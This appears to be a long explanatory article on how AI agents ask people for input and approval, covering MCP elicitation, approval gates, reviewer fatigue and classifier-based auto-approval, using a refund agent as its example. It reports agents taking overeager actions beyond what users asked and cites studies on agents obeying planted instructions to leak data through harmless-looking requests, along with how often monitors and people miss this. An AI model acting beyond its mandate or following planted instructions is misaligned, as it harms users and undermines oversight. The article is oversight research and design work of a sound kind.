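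The samples were also small and fairly uniform. Participants were between 21 and 35, and 27 of the 32 used AI at least frequently. Tang and colleagues gave them many questionnaires and say they report only significant results, so a reader can't tell how many comparisons were not significant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might need less help or ask better questions. Some participants said they felt "carried along" by the system's strong guidance, which could be a problem if they were approving choices they had not really considered. The researchers suggest adding light checkpoints where users can take back control.

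The study offers little guidance for an agent that consults a busy expert, because its participants were present throughout. They had agreed to help, had nothing else to do for 15 minutes and had followed the task from its first step. None of this is true of a supervisor in a meeting. If an agent asks her six questions one after another and she takes 40 minutes to answer each, the run spends four hours waiting. Sending all six in one message might reduce the wait to 40 minutes, but then the agent can't use her first answer to decide on the second question. The system asks progressively deeper questions, which suits someone at the keyboard but would work badly by email.

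The experiment also left out the burden on the person who answers. An expert has to stop other work, read the context and then get back into the interrupted task, and the agent's user doesn't see that effort. Tang and colleagues recommend measuring completion times and testing longer tasks with higher stakes. A test of asynchronous help would also need to vary the delay and count the expert's time. Until someone runs one, the study gives moderate support to letting an agent lead and consult a user who is present.

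### When the model does not ask

A model that decides when to ask for input may fail to ask when it should. In the refund case, the model had a reason to ask because the search returned two accounts. If the search had returned only the one under the customer's current address, the model would have had no sign that another existed. The argument for human-input tools depends on a model's ability to detect what it is missing, and researchers have begun to measure this ability.

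Sometimes the model cannot ask at all. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* says that a developer who limits Claude to a list of tools, perhaps to make a read-only agent, must include AskUserQuestion in the list, or Claude can't ask clarifying questions. Anthropic and OpenClaw also withhold their question tools from subagents, the agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. If a subagent handles the payment and finds the two accounts, it has to report the uncertainty to the main agent or guess, and the developer should tell it which to do.

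Supporters of human-input tools can reply that a developer can use them together with gates. Both kinds of request reach the same function in Anthropic's kit, so adding one to the other takes a few lines of code. The refund agent would ask the customer about the account, search again, and call `issue_refund` with the third account and $400. The gate would then hold the call for the supervisor to review, whether or not the model had asked anyone a question. The application could also show her the customer's answer beside the request, which would give her more information for her decision.

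The two can interfere with each other. Suppose the supervisor reduces the refund from $400 to $300 when she approves it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude sees the tool's result but isn't told that anyone changed the input. If the result is only "refund issued", the agent may tell the customer that $400 is on its way. The refund tool should therefore return the amount and account it used.

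Even together, a gate and a question tool miss some mistakes. A $90 refund needs no approval, so if the model picks an account without asking, the refund goes out. A developer who foresees this can require the question by making `issue_refund` fail whenever the search found more than one account and the program has no recorded answer from the customer. This rule works because the program can count the accounts in a search result, but it doesn't help when the search finds one account and the customer paid from another. In that case, the payment provider's server may be the first part of the system with evidence of a mistake, because its records show which account the money came from.

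## The case for questions that come from the tool's server

Suppose the model calls `issue_refund` with account A-1041 and the order number without asking anyone. The payment provider's records show that the customer paid from her third account and closed it last week, so the refund can't go there and she has to choose another account. Nothing would have prompted the model or an approval gate to ask her this earlier, because only the provider's server had a record of the closure.

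MCP's designers created elicitation for cases like this one. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide to clients, a server without it has to require all the information at the start or fail when some is missing. Requiring everything would mean naming a replacement account in every refund call, although few refunds need one. If the call fails, the model has to solve the problem. Vercel, which hosts web applications, uses the choice between two accounts as an example and warns that an agent with no way to ask "stalls or invents an answer".

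The designers also wanted the client to keep control of what the user sees and what data she shares. The server therefore sends a description of its question, and the client decides how to display it. The client must show which server sent the question, offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and let the user review and change her answers before sending them. The support software could show the form inside the chat, and a programmer's tool could print the question in a terminal.

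### Asking with a form

MCP added elicitation in June 2025. Since the July 2026 revision, the client has declared in every request whether it can show forms, open web pages or do both. Before that, it declared this once, when it connected. An empty declaration means forms only, which keeps older clients working. The server must not use a mode that the client hasn't declared.

For the refund, the server can end the call with this result, which asks the customer to pick an account:

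```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "refund_account": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "You paid for this order from an account that has since closed. Which account should receive your $400 refund?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "account": {
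              "type": "string",
              "title": "Refund to",
              "oneOf": [
                { "const": "A-1041", "title": "Personal account (A-1041)" },
                { "const": "A-2277", "title": "Business account (A-2277)" },
                { "const": "other", "title": "Neither of these" }
              ]
            }
          },
          "required": ["account"]
        }
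      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client turns this description into a form with three choices. The customer sees the labels marked "title", and the server receives the short value marked "const". Every request must include a message explaining why the server needs the answer. This one mentions the closed account because the customer may have assumed the money would go back there.

A form can contain four kinds of field:

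| Field | What the server can specify | Possible use in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Length, or a format such as an email address or a date | Where to send the receipt |
| Number | Minimum and maximum, whole numbers only if needed | An amount between 0 and 400 |
| Yes or no | A default answer | Whether she wants a receipt |
| Choice | The options, their labels, and whether she may pick several | The account |

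The Model Context Protocol restricts forms to a flat list of fields so that clients can display them easily. A server therefore can't ask for a list of records, such as several accounts with an amount for each. It also can't add a text box that appears only when the customer picks "Neither of these", but it could show everyone an optional text box or ask a second question afterwards.

Any field can have a default, and clients that support defaults should fill it in before showing the form. This saves time on a question about receipts, but a default account would let a hurried customer send $400 to the wrong place in one click, so the form above has no default.

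### Accept, decline and cancel

If the customer picks the business account and submits the form, the client returns:

```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": { "account": "A-2277" }
}
```

The client should check the answer against the schema, and the server should check it again. The server should also recheck the account and the order before it issues the refund, as it should after any wait for a person.

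If she clicks "Decline", the client returns a decline action, usually without content. The server should pay nothing and stop asking the same question. The Model Context Protocol suggests offering an alternative, such as store credit. The server could also return a finished result such as "No refund issued, the customer declined to choose an account", and the agent could pass the case to an employee.

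If the customer closes the form or presses Escape, the client returns "cancel". It may also do so when a browser fails to load. The server should again pay nothing, but it may repeat the question later. It can only send a question while it is handling a call, so in practice it reports that the customer hasn't chosen yet, and the agent calls the tool again when she is ready.

The server needs to distinguish refusals from cancellations, even though no money moves in either case. If it treated both as refusals, a customer who pressed Escape by accident could lose a refund the company owes her. If it treated both as delays, a customer who had refused would keep getting the same form. The company's records would also be less useful, because many refusals suggest that customers object to the question, while many cancellations may mean that the form appears at a bad moment or doesn't load.

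### Sending the user to a web page

Suppose the customer picks "Neither of these" because she wants the money in a new account. To add one, she has to sign in to the payment provider, and the server must not ask for her password in a form. MCP's second mode, which the revision of November 2025 introduced, sends her to a web page instead:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
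    "message": "Sign in to add an account for your refund.",
    "url": "https://pay.example.com/refunds/add-account"
  }
}
```

The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The client shows her the full address and asks whether she wants to open it. It must not load the page beforehand.
2. If she agrees, the client opens the page in a browser window that neither the client nor the model can inspect. It returns "accept" to the server with no content.
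3. She signs in and adds the account. The provider stores the details under her identity.
4. When the client repeats the refund call, the server checks whether she has finished. If she has, it issues the refund, and otherwise it can ask again.

With a web page, "accept" therefore means only that she agreed to open the page, whereas with a form it comes with her answer. She may still close the page, forget her password or get distracted. A server that took "accept" to mean she had finished would try to pay an account that might not exist yet.

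*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed this design. The server returned without waiting because payments and sign-ins can take minutes and some users never finish them. It could then notify the client when the user was done. The July 2026 revision removed the notification because the client now gets the outcome by repeating the call. Clients should give the user a button for retrying or cancelling.

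Passwords, access keys and payment credentials can't go in forms because the client handles everything the user types there. The client might write a password to a log, and anyone who can read the log could then use it. It might also add the form to the conversation, and the model could then repeat the password in a message or pass it to another tool. With a web page, the secret goes directly from the user's browser to the site.

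Barbettini and Dawson rejected the idea of letting the client handle these exchanges. A client that processed payments would have to meet the card industry's security rules, which few makers of chat software would want to do. For access to other companies' services, the client would have to obtain the access keys and hand them to the server, and MCP forbids servers to pass on keys in this way.

The ban covers secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. Forms can ask for names and email addresses if the server's developer thinks it appropriate and the user can decline. The account picker is also acceptable, because knowing the label "A-2277" doesn't let anyone take money from the account. A full bank account number is harder to classify. The customer would give it to receive money, but in some countries someone with the number can also set up payments from the account, so a cautious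 developer would ask for it on the web page.

### Why elicitation survived the July revision

Until July 2026, servers could send two other kinds of request to a client. Sampling let a server have the client's model write something, and roots let it find out which folders the user was working in. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists both as deprecated, so new software should not adopt them. The project may remove them in any revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Elicitation is not on the list, but the July 2026 revision ended the separate message that servers used to send for it. Servers now put the question inside the result, as in the refund form.

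Elicitation seems to have stayed because it is harder to replace. Under the recommended replacements, a server that needs a model connects directly to a model provider, and a server that needs a folder takes it as a tool argument. The payment provider has no comparable way to reach the customer while she is talking to the support agent. It could email her, but the agent would have no part in that exchange.

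A second standard, the Agent Client Protocol, has adopted the same approach. It connects agents to the applications where people use them, such as code editors. Its version of elicitation was announced as stable on 24 July (Agent Client Protocol, 2026). It has the same two modes and three responses as MCP's, but the agent sends the question and the editor displays it. The question may be the agent's own or one it is passing on from an MCP server.

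Passing questions on can go wrong because an empty declaration means different things in the two standards. In MCP it means that the client can show forms, and in the Agent Client Protocol it means that the editor supports neither mode. If an agent copied an editor's empty declaration into its requests to the payment provider, the provider could send a form that the editor can't show. The Agent Client Protocol therefore forbids agents from copying the declaration unchanged.

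Under its rules, an editor that supports forms should return an error if it receives one it can't display, perhaps because a required field has an unknown type. It shouldn't return "decline" or "cancel", because both report what a person did. If the editor can't open web pages, the agent must not use a form to collect a password. It has to find another safe method or let the operation fail.

### Which applications can show the question

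A server can send the user a question only if the user's application supports elicitation, and most applications probably don't. *Example Clients*, an official, community-maintained list from the Model Context Protocol, included 113 applications in late May 2026, and 16 were listed as supporting elicitation. Most of the 16 are tools for programmers, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and VS Code. ChatGPT, Claude's web and desktop applications and Gemini CLI were not listed as supporting it. Developers submit their own entries, so some may be out of date.

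*MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, provides more recent evidence on fewer products. It is based on five vendors' documentation as of October 2026. The documentation for Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code stated support for elicitation, while the pages for Zed and Gemini CLI didn't mention it. *MCP Clients* also reports a test in which Claude Code connected to a server and declared support for both forms and web pages. But Claude Code answers such questions only in interactive terminal sessions, so a server may not get an answer when a script starts the agent overnight.

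Clients also took time to adopt the new revision. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026), last checked in late July, shows that 2 of 22 clients had adopted it, both developer tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was coming across Claude products, and Claude Code used the new revision in the October test. Zuplo advises developers to build servers that prefer the new revision but still accept older clients. The payment provider would then have to support two ways of sending the same question.

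The provider also needs a plan for clients that can't ask questions. The server could return MCP's error for a required capability that the client hasn't declared, but that would leave the refund unpaid. It is more useful to return an ordinary tool result that explains the problem: "Refund not issued. The account that paid for this order is closed. The customer's open accounts are A-1041 and A-2277." The model can then ask the customer through a human-input tool or in the chat.

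### What the model and the user may miss

Critics could argue that this fallback is better than elicitation even when the client supports forms. According to a developers' guide to the Model Context Protocol, the client shows an elicitation question directly to the user, and the model doesn't see it. The client then repeats the call itself, and the model reads only the final result. In the refund case, the model asked for a payment to A-1041 and the customer redirected it to A-2277. As with a supervisor's edit at a gate, the agent may then tell her that the refund went to A-1041 unless the result names the account that the server paid.

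An approval gate can miss the change too. Suppose a supervisor approved $400 for A-1041 before the call reached the provider. When the client repeats the call, the arguments still contain A-1041, and the client sends the customer's answer alongside them. A gate that checks only the arguments lets the call through because they match what the supervisor approved, and the money goes to an account she never saw. The host can prevent this with forms, because the answer passes through the client and the host can send the changed payment back to her for approval. It can't with a web page, because the customer's entries never reach the client.

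Keeping the model out of the exchange also prevents it from dropping an option, rewording the question or answering for the customer based on a misreading of the chat. This matters most when the answer has to come from a person, as with consent or a choice about where her money goes. The server also gets an answer in a fixed format, which it can check without interpreting free text.

The user may lack context in a different way, because the provider's server wrote its message without reading the conversation. If the support software shows the form to an employee instead of the customer, the employee may have forty cases open and not know which order the message refers to. The request has no field for naming who should answer, so the server can't direct it to the customer. A good client can make up for much of this by showing the form next to the conversation and the pending call. MCP also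 recommends making clear what information the server is requesting and why. How well this works depends on the client, and MCP's designers support their case with examples instead of user trials.

The objection is strongest when the model probably has the answer. If the customer wrote earlier that she wanted the money in her business account, a form makes her repeat herself. If the tool instead returned an ordinary result listing the two accounts, the model could call it again with A-2277 without asking her. The objection is weak for passwords, which the model shouldn't see, and for decisions that the company wants the customer to make herself. A developer could therefore have the tool report missing facts to the model first, and keep elicitation for secrets, consent and facts that the conversation is unlikely to contain.

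Each server requests input independently, so a run that uses five servers could show the user five forms. No server has access to the total number of questions she has already answered.

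## The case for asking people less often

A customer who has already filled in four forms probably reads the fifth less carefully, as does a supervisor with dozens of refunds to approve. Some developers conclude that agents should ask people much less often. They would restrict most actions with technical limits, let software judge most of the others, and involve people only in decisions where their attention could change the outcome. Reviewing every action "produces rubber-stamp approvals", according to *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

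Approval fatigue means people stop paying close attention to requests because they have already approved so many. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sending a supervisor fewer requests helps with fatigue, but she may still assume the agent had a good reason for choosing an account.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but this is only weak evidence that they read plans more closely. Most single commands are routine, while a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

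Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about agents and files, found 80 cases in which users had let agents act without asking. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports can't show how often this causes problems, since nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

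Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in normal use. It covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public interface. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the material and did not read it themselves.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) The researchers think experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

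Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked the user to choose between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. When users interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

These patterns have other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start, or may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The study also can't show whether users interrupted in time. A late interruption may do little harm in programming, where people can usually restore an old version of a file, but a company can't easily recover a refund sent to the wrong account. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without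 necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions.

Other research supports the more limited point that approval is only one form of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Besides giving approval, the developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result.

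### What a 93% approval rate shows

A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses those 10 and another 60 that are harmless but unnecessary, so she approves 93%. A second reviewer also approves 93%, but at random and without reading the requests, so on average he lets through 9.3 of the 10 harmful ones.

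The calculation works for other numbers too. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that she refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

When 1% of requests are harmful, raising *c* from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, so the rate mostly depends on how many harmless requests people refuse. Without the 60 unnecessary requests, the careful reviewer would approve 99%.

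For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive, that Claude made fewer bad requests, or both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that loosens its rules after each approval could therefore be learning from a user who no longer reads the requests.

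### Sandboxes and classifiers

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. An agent can work inside one without asking, because its mistakes stay contained. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes an option to run Claude Code's commands in a sandbox. But Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. A refund also takes effect outside the sandbox. The nearest equivalent to a sandbox for refunds would be a payment key that can only return money to the account that paid, up to a fixed limit.

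For actions that a sandbox can't contain, some coding agents now use a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, clearly harmless actions such as reading a file skip this check. The classifier compares the rest with what the user asked for. It ignores the agent's explanations because they might mislead it. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders only what the first blocked.

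When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to a person, or stops if nobody is there. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines the two methods. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, the agent works in a sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent decides on its requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, that the reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and that 99.93% of all actions go ahead. The last two figures imply that about 8% of actions reach the reviewer and the rest stay inside the sandbox.

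The table below gives the published error rates. An action is "overeager" when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. The misses in the last column come from the catch rates in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article about configuring Codex.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | About 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
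| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 0.7% of attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions |

The table doesn't show which product is better, because each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI's 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if the users who approved those requests were right. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The first check alone would have missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

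In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for users who already check every action closely.

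Asking a person to review every blocked action could bring the fatigue back. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a classifier with Anthropic's published error rates blocks about 8 of them and 4 harmless ones. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it blocks about 40 harmless actions for each harmful one, and a person reviewing them would soon learn to expect false alarms. Letting the agent try another way first avoids most of these requests.

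A classifier could help the refund agent with one of its two problems. Anthropic designed auto mode to block, for example, an agent that was told "cancel my job", picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A similar check could stop a refund to an account the customer never named, and the agent could then ask her. The agent would still need the supervisor's permission unless the company changed its refund policy.

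### How many harmful requests people catch

Anthropic has measured how often people refuse a dangerous command, which the approval rate doesn't show. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only 6 of those it allowed.

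Testers also seemed to become less attentive as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the 7% that the random reviewer catches.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are in their own work, because the testers had no projects to lose. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused here, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

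Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. Separately, the firm Apollo Research built synthetic attacks to test the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

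An independent experiment gives less reason to expect that people will be more careful if they get fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

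One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group saw only 10 requests, including all 7 that went too far, because a model had already cleared 8 harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so the shorter list did not make them better at catching it. A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Together, their rules and decisions blocked about 40% of all overreach.

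Yan's experiment was too short to test fatigue, since the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on all its decisions. Some of the overreach was also mild. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly a sign of inattention. Yan also recruited extra people only for the third group, so the assignment was not fully random. Still, the experiment suggests that people approve unrequested actions for reasons other than tiredness, perhaps because the actions look helpful.

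*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The rate at which reviewers tired was an assumption, but the result makes sense, because a company that halved its requests by no longer asking about dangerous actions would make things worse.

### Fewer approvals, with reasons

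Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people can't usefully review everything but doubt that asking less often is enough. They argue that relying on automated systems erodes the skills and situational understanding that reviewers need. They take this from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A supervisor who sees only three refunds a month won't be tired from reviewing them, but she may no longer know how the payment system works.

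They propose asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions for review together, and making the reviewer think before she agrees. In one version, she records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. This counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with a machine's answer when it comes first. In another, the screen shows her a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

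For the $400 refund, the supervisor would open the order history and write down the account and the amount she thinks the company should pay. The software would then show her the agent's proposal and hold the payment if it differed from her answer. If each check took two minutes, 40 refunds a day would take her 80 minutes, and five would take 10. Reasoned approval therefore works best when the company has already removed most routine requests.

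Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors in an agent's work to see whether supervisors catch them. This measures *c* directly, much as Anthropic's swapped command did. If a supervisor misses several, the company could give her a break or rotate the work. The researchers recognise that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

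They also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train agents on those approvals, the training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and expects the user to authorise each step. The difference is real, but some of their evidence of lasting harm comes from self-reports and early studies of other tasks, such as writing essays.

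Their article is a position paper and doesn't test reasoned approval with agents. Research on earlier AI systems gives some support for making people think first, though users may like such systems less. A busy supervisor could also type "looks fine" every time. A trial would need to measure how many harmful requests people catch when they must give reasons, and how many legitimate ones they delay.

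### What a request should show

A reviewer can't give good reasons for a decision if the request leaves out the facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traced 31 incidents to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in use are a raw command on a single line. More detailed displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mostly appear with less common kinds of approval.

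*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows planted instructions to copy the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

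Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
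| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth display showed the reviewer that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but didn't call this a violation. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where the reviewer let through 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller displays.

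The sample was small and the analysis exploratory. Half the requests were harmful, which probably made reviewers more alert than they would be at work. With the shortest description, they approved 55% of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, approved it 86% of the time. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to rarity alone, but we would expect such a gap if people stop looking for things they rarely find.

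More detail can also make people wrongly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display to help users find mistakes in an agent's record of its steps. The display raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They felt about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

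A useful request to approve the refund would therefore give the amount, the account, the policy that requires approval, and the record linking that account to the order. The record matters most, because without it the supervisor can't tell whether the agent found the account in the payment history or guessed. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether anyone can undo the action. If the software finds no payment record, it should report that in the request. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to people, stating what evidence is missing, and letting software decide the cases it can settle from the record.

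## Waiting for an answer: holding the call open, or ending it and retrying

The refund call is still unfinished when the payment provider's form appears on the customer's screen, and she may take ten seconds or ten minutes to answer. Until July 2026, an MCP server kept the call open while it waited. Now the server ends the call, and the client sends it again with her answer. The new design costs much less to run on many machines, but it makes tools harder to write and adds another way for developers to pay a refund twice by mistake.

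### Holding the call open

In the original design, from June 2025, the server replied to the refund call with a stream, a web response that stays open so the server can send several messages through it. The server sent its question through the stream. The client showed the form and returned the customer's answer in a separate request. The server then issued the refund, sent the result through the same stream and closed it.

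This let developers write a tool as a plain sequence of steps. The example leaves out what happens if the customer declines.

```python
async def issue_refund(order, amount):
    check_order(order, amount)
    answer = await ask_customer("Which account should receive your refund?")
    return pay(answer.account, amount)
```

The function pauses at `await` and continues from the same point when the answer arrives. Its variables stay in memory, so it checks the order only once, whereas a LangGraph node would repeat the check after the pause.

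The drawback of holding calls open is that the server has to keep every paused function in memory and its connection open. The average number of open calls equals the rate at which the server asks questions multiplied by the average wait. If the provider asks two customers a second and they take three minutes on average, about 360 calls are open at once. If the average wait rises to an hour because some customers are away, about 7,200 are open. Some hosting environments can't keep connections open that long, and some customers never answer.

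### Why this fails across many machines

A busy provider runs copies of its server on many machines, and a load balancer distributes incoming requests among them. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (SEP-2322; Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal that led to the new design, describes how this arrangement breaks a call that is waiting for an answer. Suppose the load balancer sends the refund call to machine A, which asks the customer for an account. Her answer arrives as a new request, which the load balancer may send to machine B. Machine A then keeps waiting for an answer that machine B has already received. With ten machines and random distribution, the answer reaches the wrong machine nine times out of ten.

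Providers had two ways around this. The machines could save their open questions in a shared database, so that the answer could get back to machine A. But the database cost money, and if it failed, every tool that depended on it failed too. Someone also had to decide when to delete old questions, since deleting them early saved space but cut off customers who were slow to answer. Alternatively, the load balancer could use a cookie to send all of one client's requests to the same machine. This was often cheaper, but it spread the work unevenly, and if machine A went down, its open calls were lost.

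Roth and colleagues argue that most tools don't justify either expense. They call a tool "ephemeral" if it can start from scratch when the answer arrives, as a weather lookup can. A "persistent" tool builds up work it can't easily repeat, such as setting up a virtual computer, and usually has a database already. They say these difficulties are why few remote servers had adopted elicitation and similar features, but they give no figures.

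The rest of the protocol had a similar problem. A client had to open a session before it could call any tool over the web, and the session's identifier usually tied the client to one machine. The July revision removed sessions and the opening exchange to make the protocol stateless. A server that needs to connect several calls can still return an identifier, such as a case number, for the model to pass back as an argument. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this often works better than a hidden session because the identifier is visible to the model, which can use it with other tools. The model can also lose the identifier or pass the wrong one, so a server should check that the case number matches the order.

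### Ending the call and repeating it

The replacement is the multi round-trip request, in which each message contains everything the server needs to act on it. The refund exchange has four messages. The examples omit the metadata that every request must include.

The client first sends an ordinary tool call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
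    "arguments": {
      "case": "C-8841", "order": "O-5512",
      "account": "A-1041", "amount": 400
    }
  }
}
```

The server finds that the customer paid from an account that has since closed. It replies with a question, here in a shorter form than before, and this reply ends call 7:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
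      "refund_account": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Which account should receive your $400 refund?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "account": { "type": "string",
                           "enum": ["A-1041", "A-2277", "other"] }
            },
            "required": ["account"]
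          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.kJ8xQ0mZ..."
  }
}
```

No connection stays open while the customer decides. When she picks her business account, the client repeats the call with the same arguments and adds her answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "case": "C-8841", "order": "O-5512",
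      "account": "A-1041", "amount": 400
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "refund_account": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "account": "A-2277" }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.kJ8xQ0mZ..."
  }
}
```

Any of the provider's machines can handle this request. The machine that receives it issues the refund and returns a normal result under the number 8, with `resultType` set to "complete".

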